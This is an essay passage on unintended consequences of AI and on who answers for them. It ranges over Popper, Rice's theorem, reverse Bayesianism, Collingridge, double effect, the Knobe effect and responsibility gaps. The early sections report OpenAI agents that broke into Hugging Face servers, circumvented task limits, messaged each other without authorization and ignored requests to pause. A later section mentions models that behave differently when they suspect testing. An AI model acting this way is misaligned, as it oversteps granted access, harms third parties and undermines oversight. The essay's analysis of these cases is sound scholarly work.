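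One could test these explanations by telling agents that their score depends only on the code, not on how they got it. If they then lost interest in the scorer, understanding it was a means. If agents with nothing left to gain still worked for the collective without being told to, the case for a new end would be much stronger. OpenAI ran a different test, in which the instructions and controls of its ordinary product cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This shows that the behaviour depended heavily on conditions, but it doesn't show which end the behaviour served.

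OpenAI found that attempts to get round the limits of a task became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. Unauthorized messages between agents also increased. The agents may therefore have helped their peers out of a habit formed in training, rather than because they came to value helping them in July.

The outside investigation could not settle this. OpenAI had limited it to a few weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than they could read, so they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it, although some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and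 may have described the agents too charitably. Their judgement about the main motive suggests that the agents were pursuing an old end. Loyalty to the collective is a plausible new end, but nobody has yet shown that the agents had it.

### Features to manage or failures to train away

After the incident, OpenAI treated much of the agents' behaviour as a failure that better training should correct. It is building training tasks that reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping. Other tasks teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents and to stick to their original task even when they discover new tools or passwords.

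The South African scholar Willem Fourie thinks the underlying tendency will remain. His *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) compares AI systems to a bed. According to Aristotle, an oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, but wood has no tendency of its own to be slept on. A carpenter imposes that end, and people maintain it by sleeping in the bed. In Fourie's view, designers and users likewise impose every end an AI system has.

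An imposed end still has consequences that nobody chose. Aristotle called these hypothetically necessary, meaning that the end cannot be achieved without them. Building a house, for example, requires bricks and beams, or something like them. If a firm rewards a system for completing long projects but gives it few resources, acquiring resources may become necessary even though nobody asked for it. Fourie adds that some behaviour arises by accident from the combination of training, a user's request and the system's surroundings. He concludes that instrumental goals are not bugs, and that people should manage them by shaping a system's ends and surroundings, for instance by having it plan less far ahead.

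Some evidence suggests that training can remove such tendencies. *Correct, Don't Delete* cites an experiment in which 35 steps of training on secure code, or on correct health advice, realigned a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code. The newer models in the investment fund also resisted pressure that had swayed older ones. But the corrections of 2026 suggest that the effects of retraining may not last, and Anthropic's model learned to behave well in conversation but not when acting as an agent.

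Fourie infers too quickly that what is useful is necessary. A server password would help the coding agent, but the agent can pass ten tests without it. The impossible ExploitGym tasks fit his account better, because cheating was the only way to pass them. But cheating was necessary only because of the end the agents were given. If OpenAI rewards agents for either solving a task or reporting that it is impossible, which is roughly what it now proposes, they no longer need to cheat. Such training removes the tendency by changing the imposed end, which Fourie's theory allows and recommends.

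He is more persuasive about the problem that remains. No company can reward an agent for stopping at every obstacle, because nobody would pay for an agent that gave up so easily. As long as companies reward persistence, agents will be under some pressure to use means nobody requested, and training will have to distinguish good persistence from bad in situations that designers have not seen. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a point in favour of management, since it came from ordinary instructions and controls and did not require retraining the model.

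### Whether a machine can have ends at all

Everything so far has described machines as if they had aims. Arike and colleagues do so deliberately, following the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside it. Fourie also regards talk of a machine's goals as a description of how it functions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that words such as "desire" and "ambition" may be convenient but can obscure causes by suggesting that danger depends on human-like feelings.

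Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a stricter standard in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They argue that an agent's actions must depend on its abilities, its surroundings, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions and goals then change these factors, which influence what it does next. This is close to Wundt's cycle, and it does not require the agent to be alive or conscious. They concluded that the language models of the time did not qualify, but that a system with a lasting memory and suitable tools might. The message board in the Hugging Face incident gave agents a lasting record to build on, but hundreds of agents shared it, so it is unclear which individual's history it was.

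Even a system that met this standard might not choose its own ends. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, wrote that no existing software agents set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. The Hugging Face incident does not clearly contradict this, because every agent in it began with a task from OpenAI. Still, an agent given an overall goal by its developer could acquire new ends, as the man on the allotment did after starting with an ordinary reason to grow vegetables.

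If "end" is only a useful description, the question about the coding agent becomes easier to answer. We can change the conditions and see whether we predict its behaviour better by assuming that it aims at speed or that it still aims at passing ten tests. If both assumptions work equally well, as they may in some cases, no further fact would decide which end the agent really had.

But this approach covers only part of Wundt's idea. He thought that the idea of an end moves the will only through the feeling attached to it, and none of these experiments shows whether a machine feels anything. The features that Vetter and colleagues adjusted are somewhat more than a useful description, since changing them changes what the model does, but a feature for sarcasm is not an idea of a result. Heterogenesis of ends in machines is therefore, at most, a claim about patterns of behaviour. The claim still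 matters in practice, because Hugging Face lost control of its servers whether or not the machine felt anything.

*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that most research assumes a system's aims are fixed, so designers need only find the right ones before the system starts to act. If a system's aims can change while it works, designers also have to control how they change, and testing the system before release would show only which aims it started with.

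### Ends that no single system has

A group of machines can seem to pursue an end that none of its members has. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and cannot be deduced from the parts alone. Their scenarios are hypothetical. In one, energy-trading agents all follow the same signals. In another, interacting agents in a welfare system end up scoring citizens, though nobody set up a scoring scheme.

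Suppose 10,000 households each have a program that charges their car when electricity is cheapest. At two in the morning the price falls, all 10,000 cars start to charge, and the local grid fails. Each program did what its owner wanted, but someone who saw only the pattern might suspect sabotage, just as a visitor to Schelling's two streets might suspect a law.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a less pure example. They discussed a common aim, divided the work and followed coordinators, one of which sent about a tenth of all assignments in the periods when it was active. To that extent, the group's aim was also an aim of its members. But the agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. They gave the "swarm" a name, but that does not show that it had a single mind.

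Pricing programs are a better example. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues simulated markets in which two or more programs learned by trial and error to set prices, each rewarded only for its own profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, after which prices gradually rose again. Human sellers who agreed to do this would be running a cartel, but a regulator who examined any one program's objective would find only the goal of earning money for its owner.

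## How much can designers foresee?

The designer of one of Calvano's pricing programs could have read its objective many times without learning that it would keep prices high. Whether she could have found out another way depends on why the result was a surprise. Van de Poel separates three causes of unintended consequences: designers may not have looked carefully enough for an effect, they may have been unable to know about it however careful they were, or the effect may have depended on choices that other people, or the system itself, had yet to make. What Merton called ignorance could be either of the first two, and more effort helps only with the first. In the pricing case a simulation was enough to reveal the effect, so a careful designer could have found it.

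### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that some consequences are impossible to foresee. He was attacking the belief, which he found in Marx, that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Popper replied that history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that because nobody can predict this by scientific methods, nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on it.

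The argument depends on the claim about knowledge. Popper held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Suppose a mathematician tries to predict today the proof she will find next month. She has not predicted the proof if she leaves out the difficult lines, but if she includes every line, she has already found it.

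A product's effects can depend on later discoveries in the same way. In 1978 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published an encryption method that is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor worked out how a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could do this. Anyone who has stored messages encrypted this way may therefore be able to read them one day. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman could not have foreseen Shor's method in detail without inventing it themselves.

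They did foresee that a fast way of factoring would break their code, and said so in their article. Popper's argument allows for this kind of foresight because he distinguished conditional predictions, which state what will happen if something else does, from prophecies, which state what will happen unconditionally. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats its motions. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so designers mostly have to work with conditional predictions. These can still be useful, since a bank that knows what would break its encryption can prepare a replacement.

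Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's main premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but this does not prove that there will be any. The article adds that people can know something about the future without knowing all of it. For example, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

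Both points are correct, and Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, also discusses where Popper's critique goes too far. But *Popper and the Course of History* accepts that unexpected discoveries will probably keep influencing history, so Popper's argument still limits how much detail designers can foresee about effects that depend on them. It does not apply to the parents' response to the day-care fine or to users' attachment to GPT-4o, because neither depended on a new scientific discovery.

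### What Rice's theorem rules out

The theory of computation sets a different limit, on what anyone can learn by examining a program. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Rice proved that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour (the outputs it gives for its inputs) has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can tell whether any program will ever print the word "delete".

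1. Take any program, A, and write a new program, B, which runs A without showing its output and prints "delete" if A stops.
2. Give B to the checker.
3. If the checker finds that B will print "delete", then A stops. If it finds that B will not, then A runs for ever.
4. The checker could therefore settle the question for every program A. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

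Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that designers already have a "judge", a function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, no program can decide for an arbitrary AI system whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge.

The word "arbitrary" is essential because the theorem does not show that any particular system is unpredictable. If a program only switches a traffic light between red, amber and green, anyone can see from its few lines of code that it never prints "delete". Designers could also, in principle, check a neural network that takes inputs of a fixed size and always finishes by trying every input, but this can take too long. An input of 10 bits has only 1,024 possible values, while trying every 100-bit input at a billion checks a second would take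 about 40 trillion years.

Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems so that safety follows from the design. For example, a system could submit each output to the judge and replace any it rejects with a harmless one. An agent that works in a loop might never finish, so its designers would also have to limit its number of steps.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes theorems about the limits of verification as worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that no universal procedure for certifying the safety of highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. Designers can still have a quick checker that never approves a dangerous program if they accept that it will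 also reject many safe ones.

Rice's theorem also has only limited bearing on unintended effects, because it concerns a program's outputs, and a designer can know every output without knowing what it will do to people. The owners of the Haifa day-care centres knew the exact wording of their notice about the fine, but they did not know that more parents would then come late. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose has a related weakness, since it stops only what the judge rejects, and somebody has to think of a harm before writing it into the judge. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

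### Possibilities that nobody has in mind

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all. People can test for or insure against an event they think unlikely, but not one they have never thought of.

Standard probability theory cannot easily represent this. Bayes's rule is a way to revise probabilities after learning something, but it assumes that the list of possibilities is complete. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed what they called reverse Bayesianism, a rule for adding to the list. Someone who discovers a possibility adds it and scales down the probabilities of the others in proportion. This reverses the Bayesian procedure of deleting a possibility that evidence excludes and scaling up the others in proportion.

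In the earlier example of the firm that tells a program to reduce late deliveries, the designer first thinks of two outcomes. She gives a probability of 0.8 to the program rescheduling the lorries and 0.2 to its making no difference. A colleague then points out that the program could cancel the orders most likely to be late. The designer gives this a probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the other two outcomes. The rule keeps their probabilities in the ratio of four to one, so these become 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

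| Outcome | Before the discovery | If she gives the new outcome 0.1 | If she gives the new outcome 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reschedules the lorries | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Makes no difference | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Cancels orders | Not thought of | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The last two columns are both consistent with the rule. The rule specifies how to treat the old outcomes, but the designer has to decide for herself how likely the new one is, perhaps by looking at what similar programs have done.

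Even keeping the old ratio is not always right. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that becoming aware of a new possibility can be a reason to revise how likely one thinks the old ones are. If the designer realizes that cancelling an order takes one step and rescheduling a lorry takes twenty, she has a reason to lower the probability of rescheduling in particular.

The rule also does not determine how much probability she should reserve for outcomes nobody has thought of yet. Before her colleague spoke, her two probabilities added up to 1, so she had reserved nothing. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who know they may be missing something, but the size of the reserve is still up to each person.

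In 1953 the British statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Turing, for estimating the chance that the next of many repeated trials will produce a new kind of result. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If a firm runs a program 500 times and sees ten kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next run will fail in a new way is about 10 in 500, or 2 per cent. This holds only if the next run resembles the first 500. The method doesn't account for effects that take a year, or 10,000 users, to appear.

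### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people could easily alter a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so well established that altering it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes had become the greater worry, people had built suburbs that depended on cars.

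The dilemma is less severe for products that are easier to withdraw. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, but a city can't remove a ring road that quickly. The dilemma is also less severe if some of the designers' early ignorance comes from not having looked.

### Do researchers look ahead?

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists and found that none proactively looked for unintended consequences of their research, although all 20 thought it important to consider them and 18 had seen them result from their own work. The interviewees came from ten North American institutions, and half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about unintended consequences, and four said they spent none.

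Most of the researchers had learned of problems by chance, from a colleague's remark or after they had released something. One researcher put a demonstration program online without expecting many people to try it. The public entered more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights repairing it.

Some participants relied on their university's ethics board, although American rules bar these boards from considering the effects of research on society. Others reasoned that work intended to do good was unlikely to do harm. Doctoral students expected their supervisors to notice problems, while several professors thought students had learned to spot them in ethics courses. Participants also lacked a standard method for anticipating consequences and worked in a system that rewards rapid publication.

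One participant had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and remarked that "that is kind of why they were funding us". Designers could foresee this effect without a special method, because a funder may use the work it has paid for.

Do and colleagues chose a small sample to cover many fields, so the proportions may not hold for computer scientists in general. The interviews also cannot show that the participants would have found the effects if they had looked. Two members of the team, Rock Pang and Katharina Reinecke, later helped to test this with Blip, a tool they and their colleagues described in 2024. Blip uses a language model to collect reports of technology's harms from online articles. With its help, 15 computer science researchers listed more harms, and more varied ones, than they could from memory or by searching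 the web, including some they had never considered. So a researcher may be unaware of a possibility that other people have already written about, and this is fairly easy to correct.

Simply requiring researchers to write about consequences may achieve less. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring a statement of each paper's wider impact, which it later replaced with a checklist. The interview participants called such statements superficial, partly because researchers write them after designing the study.

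Applicants for certain research grants at Stanford University must describe how their work might harm society, and a panel responds before they receive any money. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel had reviewed 41 proposals and that 58 per cent of the applicants they surveyed thought the process had influenced their research design. The survey result is encouraging, but it measures researchers' opinions, not whether the changes prevented any harm.

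### The record of forecasters

To foresee a technology's effects, designers also need some idea of what it will be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely it was that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field put the probability at about 9 per cent, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, at about 2 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

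In a 2026 report on forecasts about AI research, the institute compared newer predictions with results. It concluded that recent scores on standard tests suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts are about capabilities, not side effects. The institute could write the question about the mathematics medal in advance, and afterwards everyone could agree on the answer. Few people in 2022 would have thought to ask how many users would protest when a company withdrew a chatbot. Forecasts of side effects may therefore be worse than forecasts of capabilities, but the institute's results cannot show this. The results do give designers a reason for caution, because a designer who thinks no agent will be able to break into a server for another five years has little reason to guard against it now.

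### Anticipating more effects

Looking harder for side effects is the easiest response, and the experiment with Blip suggests that people would often find some. But they can think of an effect without knowing how large it will be. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of self-driving cars. She cites research estimating that automation reduces the emissions from running a car by 21 per cent on average, because the car drives more efficiently. Automation also makes travel easier, and estimates of the resulting increase in household mileage range from 2 to 47 per cent.

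If both figures applied to the same cars, total running emissions would fall by about 19 per cent at the bottom of that range and rise by about 16 per cent at the top. Emissions would stay the same if driving increased by about 27 per cent. Researchers have named and studied this effect but still cannot be sure whether the cars would reduce or increase emissions. Pérez-Ortiz also reports that systematic reviews have found no established methods for anticipating indirect, cumulative and very long-term effects.

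Designers can foresee less when a machine keeps learning after its owner starts to use it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots of this kind and distinguishes uncertainties, for which designers have some evidence, from unknowns, such as what a robot will learn in a particular family's kitchen. Designers can imagine what might happen there, but they do not know how likely each scenario is.

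Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building moral reasoning into the machine, so that it can judge situations its designers did not foresee. Van de Poel doubts that this would work. Nobody fully understands what human moral capacities consist of, and he thinks the history of technology shows that when engineers build a more complex system to gain more control over its surroundings, they often create more ways for it to surprise them.

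### Testing before release

Testers can catch an effect they did not predict if they recognize it as a problem when they see it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

In this case OpenAI changed its decision because of the tests, but it had earlier released the flattering update of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. Testing therefore helps only if a company is willing to act on bad results, including vague ones. Outsiders cannot tell how much harm OpenAI prevented by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because they cannot observe what the model would have done in public use.

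Tests also involve far fewer runs than real use. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no serious failure. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If customers ran the agent a million times a day, there could be about 3,000 serious failures. Even this estimate assumes that customers use the agent as the testers did.

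A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that some models reasoned that they were probably being evaluated, which affected how often they misbehaved. Testing can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A test lasting a few weeks could not have revealed the attachment that some users formed to GPT-4o over many months.

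### Releasing in small, reversible steps

Popper's remedy for poor foresight was what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers pursue one specific goal at a time so that they can tell whether a measure has had harmful side effects and correct it. Collingridge similarly preferred technologies that people could correct cheaply after discovering a mistake.

Van de Poel applies this approach to AI. He treats introducing an AI system as an experiment on society and accepts that it will have some effects nobody foresaw. In his view, designers should concentrate on keeping the system correctable. For instance, they could make it store earlier versions of itself, so that people can restore one if it develops badly. Such safeguards should be permanent, so that the system cannot lose them as it learns.

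He also warns against trying to prevent every unplanned use. Some chainsaws run only if the user presses a switch on the rear handle, which makes it harder to saw off one's own hand, and he thinks this is worth the loss of freedom. But a system that allows only planned uses gives people less room to intervene when something goes wrong, and it rules out useful unplanned uses. If the ARPANET's designers had limited it to the uses they planned, it might never have carried email.

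In the process Van Lier and colleagues describe, developers first test a robot and make its appearance match its abilities, for example by removing eyes that cannot see. Experts then decide whether it suits a particular setting. Next, an organization such as a hospital or museum tries it, gradually widening its role and eliminating unwanted behaviour. People may use it at home only after this trial. Before each step, the remaining risk must be limited and justifiable to those who bear it, and people must be able to revise that judgement later.

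Designers can follow this procedure without predicting exactly what a robot will do. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots with animals. A dog's owner cannot say where it will run next, but she knows roughly what it can and cannot do, and can put up a fence. The comparison works less well for a language model connected to the internet, because its limits are much harder to see. Van Lier and colleagues leave open how their framework would apply to such systems and who would oversee the procedure.

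Small steps can also miss effects that appear only on a large scale. A trial with 50 of the 10,000 households that had car-charging programs would not have overloaded the grid. Pérez-Ortiz adds that people cannot safely learn by trial and error about problems such as climate change, because each intervention changes the system and may be irreversible.

Designers may be able to reverse a system without being able to reverse its effects. Van de Poel concedes in a footnote that it would be unrealistic to require every consequence to be reversible. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day, but it could not undo people's attachment to it. If a company publishes a model's numerical weights, anyone can copy them, so the company cannot recall even the model itself.

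Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability does not make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. The rule is sensible, but designers can follow it only if they know beforehand which harms are possible and which are irreversible. Gradual release therefore depends most on anticipation when mistakes could do the most harm.

Chlorofluorocarbons show how hard it can be to foresee harm. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley inhaled one of these gases and blew out a candle with it to show that, unlike many earlier refrigerants, it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers increased production over the next four decades. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured the gases in the air over the Atlantic, and in 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked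 out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. People had introduced the gases gradually and even measured them, but had not known what harm to look for. Some of these gases stay in the atmosphere for about a century, and in 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066.

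## Who answers for effects that nobody intended?

Thomas Midgley discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stops engines from knocking, and he later promoted chlorofluorocarbons. He did not intend the lead to end up in children's blood or the chlorofluorocarbons to damage the ozone layer. His lack of intent is a much better excuse for the ozone damage, because in 1930 nobody knew that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning.

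### Intending, foreseeing and failing to foresee

A person intends an effect if it is her end or her means to it. She foresees and accepts an effect if she expects it and acts anyway, without aiming at it. She negligently fails to foresee an effect if she does not expect it but a reasonably careful person in her position would have. Criminal lawyers also recognize recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm. No reasonable amount of care would have revealed the remaining effects.

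The doctrine of double effect is the classic use of the distinction between intending and foreseeing. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. Later Catholic theologians set four conditions for permitting an act with a good and a bad effect. The act must be permissible in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad.

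The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill fifty people who live beside it. The other kills fifty people in their homes to break the enemy's will to fight. The doctrine of double effect forbids the second raid because the deaths are the pilot's means, and permits the first only if destroying the factory is worth fifty lives. The American philosopher Michael Walzer added in 1977 that the pilot must also try to reduce the deaths, even at some risk to himself. So a company that knows its product will injure some users cannot defend itself merely by saying it did not intend to injure them.

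Critics object that people can describe their intentions so narrowly that almost any harm becomes a side effect. The second pilot could claim that he needs the enemy only to believe that the fifty people are dead, and that he would be glad if they came back to life after the war. Defenders reply that some effects are too close to the means to count as separate, but they have struggled to define how close an effect must be. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, doubt that intentions determine whether an act is permissible. Both sides accept that foreseen deaths count against a raid and that the pilot has to answer for them.

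Double effect concerns effects that the agent has in mind, so it does not cover negligence. Blaming someone for an effect that never crossed her mind may seem odd, and the usual answer is to look for an earlier choice. If a landlord cancels the boiler inspection to save money and the boiler poisons his tenants, he did not expect that result, but he knew what inspections are for. If he forgot the inspection, he made no such choice. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought we could still blame him if he was able to remember and had a fair chance to, though others think this is too harsh.

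### The chairman who did not care

In ordinary speech, people do not separate intending from foreseeing in the way these distinctions require. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells him that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. Half the stories had "help" in place of "harm". A second experiment, with 42 people, used a story about a lieutenant who sends his soldiers up a hill, knowing that this will move them into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

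| Story | Called the harmful side effect intentional | Called the helpful side effect intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant | 77% | 30% |

The chairman has the same aim and the same knowledge in both versions, so neither can explain the difference. People also rated how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved on a scale from 0 to 6, giving an average of 4.8 for blame but only 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this asymmetry might explain the difference in judgments of intention, because people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional.

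*The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides explanations of the effect into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman, who offered one of the second kind, thought people use the word "intentionally" to convey that the chairman is to blame, since denying that he acted intentionally would seem to excuse him. Knobe replied that they did not dispute his finding about how people use the word, only what it shows about the concept.

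Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposed that people see the harm as a drawback the chairman accepts to get his profit, and that they regard accepting such drawbacks as intentional. In one of his stories, a man buys a large drink after learning that it now costs a dollar more. Nearly everyone said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though paying it is hardly immoral. When the drink instead came with a free souvenir cup, fewer than half said that he got the cup intentionally. Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, argued instead that anyone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but that a person complies with a norm intentionally only if it guides what she does.

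Machery's story is good evidence that blame is not the whole explanation. The chairman's indifference probably matters too. In a 2008 study by Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian, a city planner regretted increasing unemployment but thought that cleaning up pollution was more urgent, and most people denied that he increased unemployment intentionally. These findings don't establish who is to blame, and Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not a final court of appeal. But they do suggest that a company will persuade few people by saying it did not intend a harm that it expected and ignored.

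### The argument for a responsibility gap

Unlike the chairman, makers of learning machines may not know what will happen, and the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is to blame starts from this difference. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary objects. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode. Similarly, a machine's manual specifies what the machine will do, and this transfers control, and responsibility with it, from the maker to the operator.

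A machine that learns in use can go beyond any manual. Matthias imagines a robot dog that experiments with ways of walking, discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. His argument has five steps:

1. We can fairly blame a person for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.
2. The maker of a machine that learns in use cannot predict everything it will do, and its operator often cannot supervise it, because it is too fast or has information that she lacks.
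3. So neither of them has enough control over some of the machine's actions.
4. We cannot blame the machine itself.
5. For those actions, there is nobody whom we can fairly blame.

Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because it needs them for tasks too complex for simpler machines. The fourth step is mostly implicit in his article, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* identifies it as an assumption of the whole debate.

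*Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the subject, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute and how much we strongly feel that somebody should bear. A harm for which nobody is responsible is therefore not always a gap. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible if a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Few people feel that somebody must be to blame for that loss, though many would feel it about the child.

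### How much foresight does blame require?

The first step is plausible only if "the relevant facts" need not include the particular accident. Suppose a jam factory knows that about one jar in 100,000 contains broken glass, but not which one. If it sells the jars unchecked, we can blame it when a customer's mouth is cut, even though it could not have predicted who would be hurt or when. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because statistics about most lifts do not guarantee that a given lift will work without error. But blame does not require such a guarantee. A toymaker who builds a robot to try out new gaits likewise knows that some of them may be fast and that children live in flats.

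Makers often decide how much control to give up, but the second step treats the loss of control as something that happens to them. The toymaker could have limited the robot's speed and still let it learn. Companies usually finish adjusting a language model's parameters before they release it, so most of its learning happens in training that they run themselves.

Matthias is more persuasive where the task is important and no safer machine is available. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A false diagnosis harms a healthy patient, but the designers chose the less dangerous kind of error. It is hard to see what they did wrong, or why anyone should be to blame if the clinic told the patient how often the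 program is mistaken.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a general argument of this sort in 2016. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argued that we could accept AI failures on similar terms if its makers had reduced the risk as far as was technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. Their objection is fair for an agent with internet access, because engineers have far less experience of how such agents fail than of how bridges fail. It is weaker for the cancer program, which does one thing and whose errors a hospital can count.

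So there may be nobody to blame in some cases where a careful company had good reason to use a learning machine and the machine caused a kind of harm that the company could not have foreseen. But the argument does not show that learning machines generally leave nobody to blame.

### Four gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame, which they call culpability. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken.

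| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | A crash involving an automated car that no single person could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot explain to a patient how a program reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to the public | A government uses software from a private supplier whose workings nobody can easily examine |
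| Active responsibility | Preventing harm and promoting shared goals | A manager considers only the technical benefits of her product |

These gaps have different causes, and some have little to do with machine learning. Long before computers could learn, large organizations could spread a decision among so many people that nobody was clearly to blame. The supplier in the third row may be keeping an ordinary program secret for commercial reasons. Closing one gap may also leave another open. A firm that pays every victim promptly may still be unable to explain what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits what people are able to do. This is more an aim than a method, but it draws attention to choices made before any accident.

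In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards holding someone responsible as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine. We can respond to a harm before identifying a culprit, and our responses can help us find out who is responsible. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* develops a similar idea about demanding answers. The injured child's parents might ask the toymaker why the robot had no speed limit. If they learn that a manager removed it to improve the reviews, the apparent gap was only a lack of information.

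But the parents might instead learn that everyone had behaved sensibly. Tigard is right that we can still demand explanations, apologies or repairs when a machine is unpredictable. That does not mean somebody always deserves blame, which is the claim Matthias denied.

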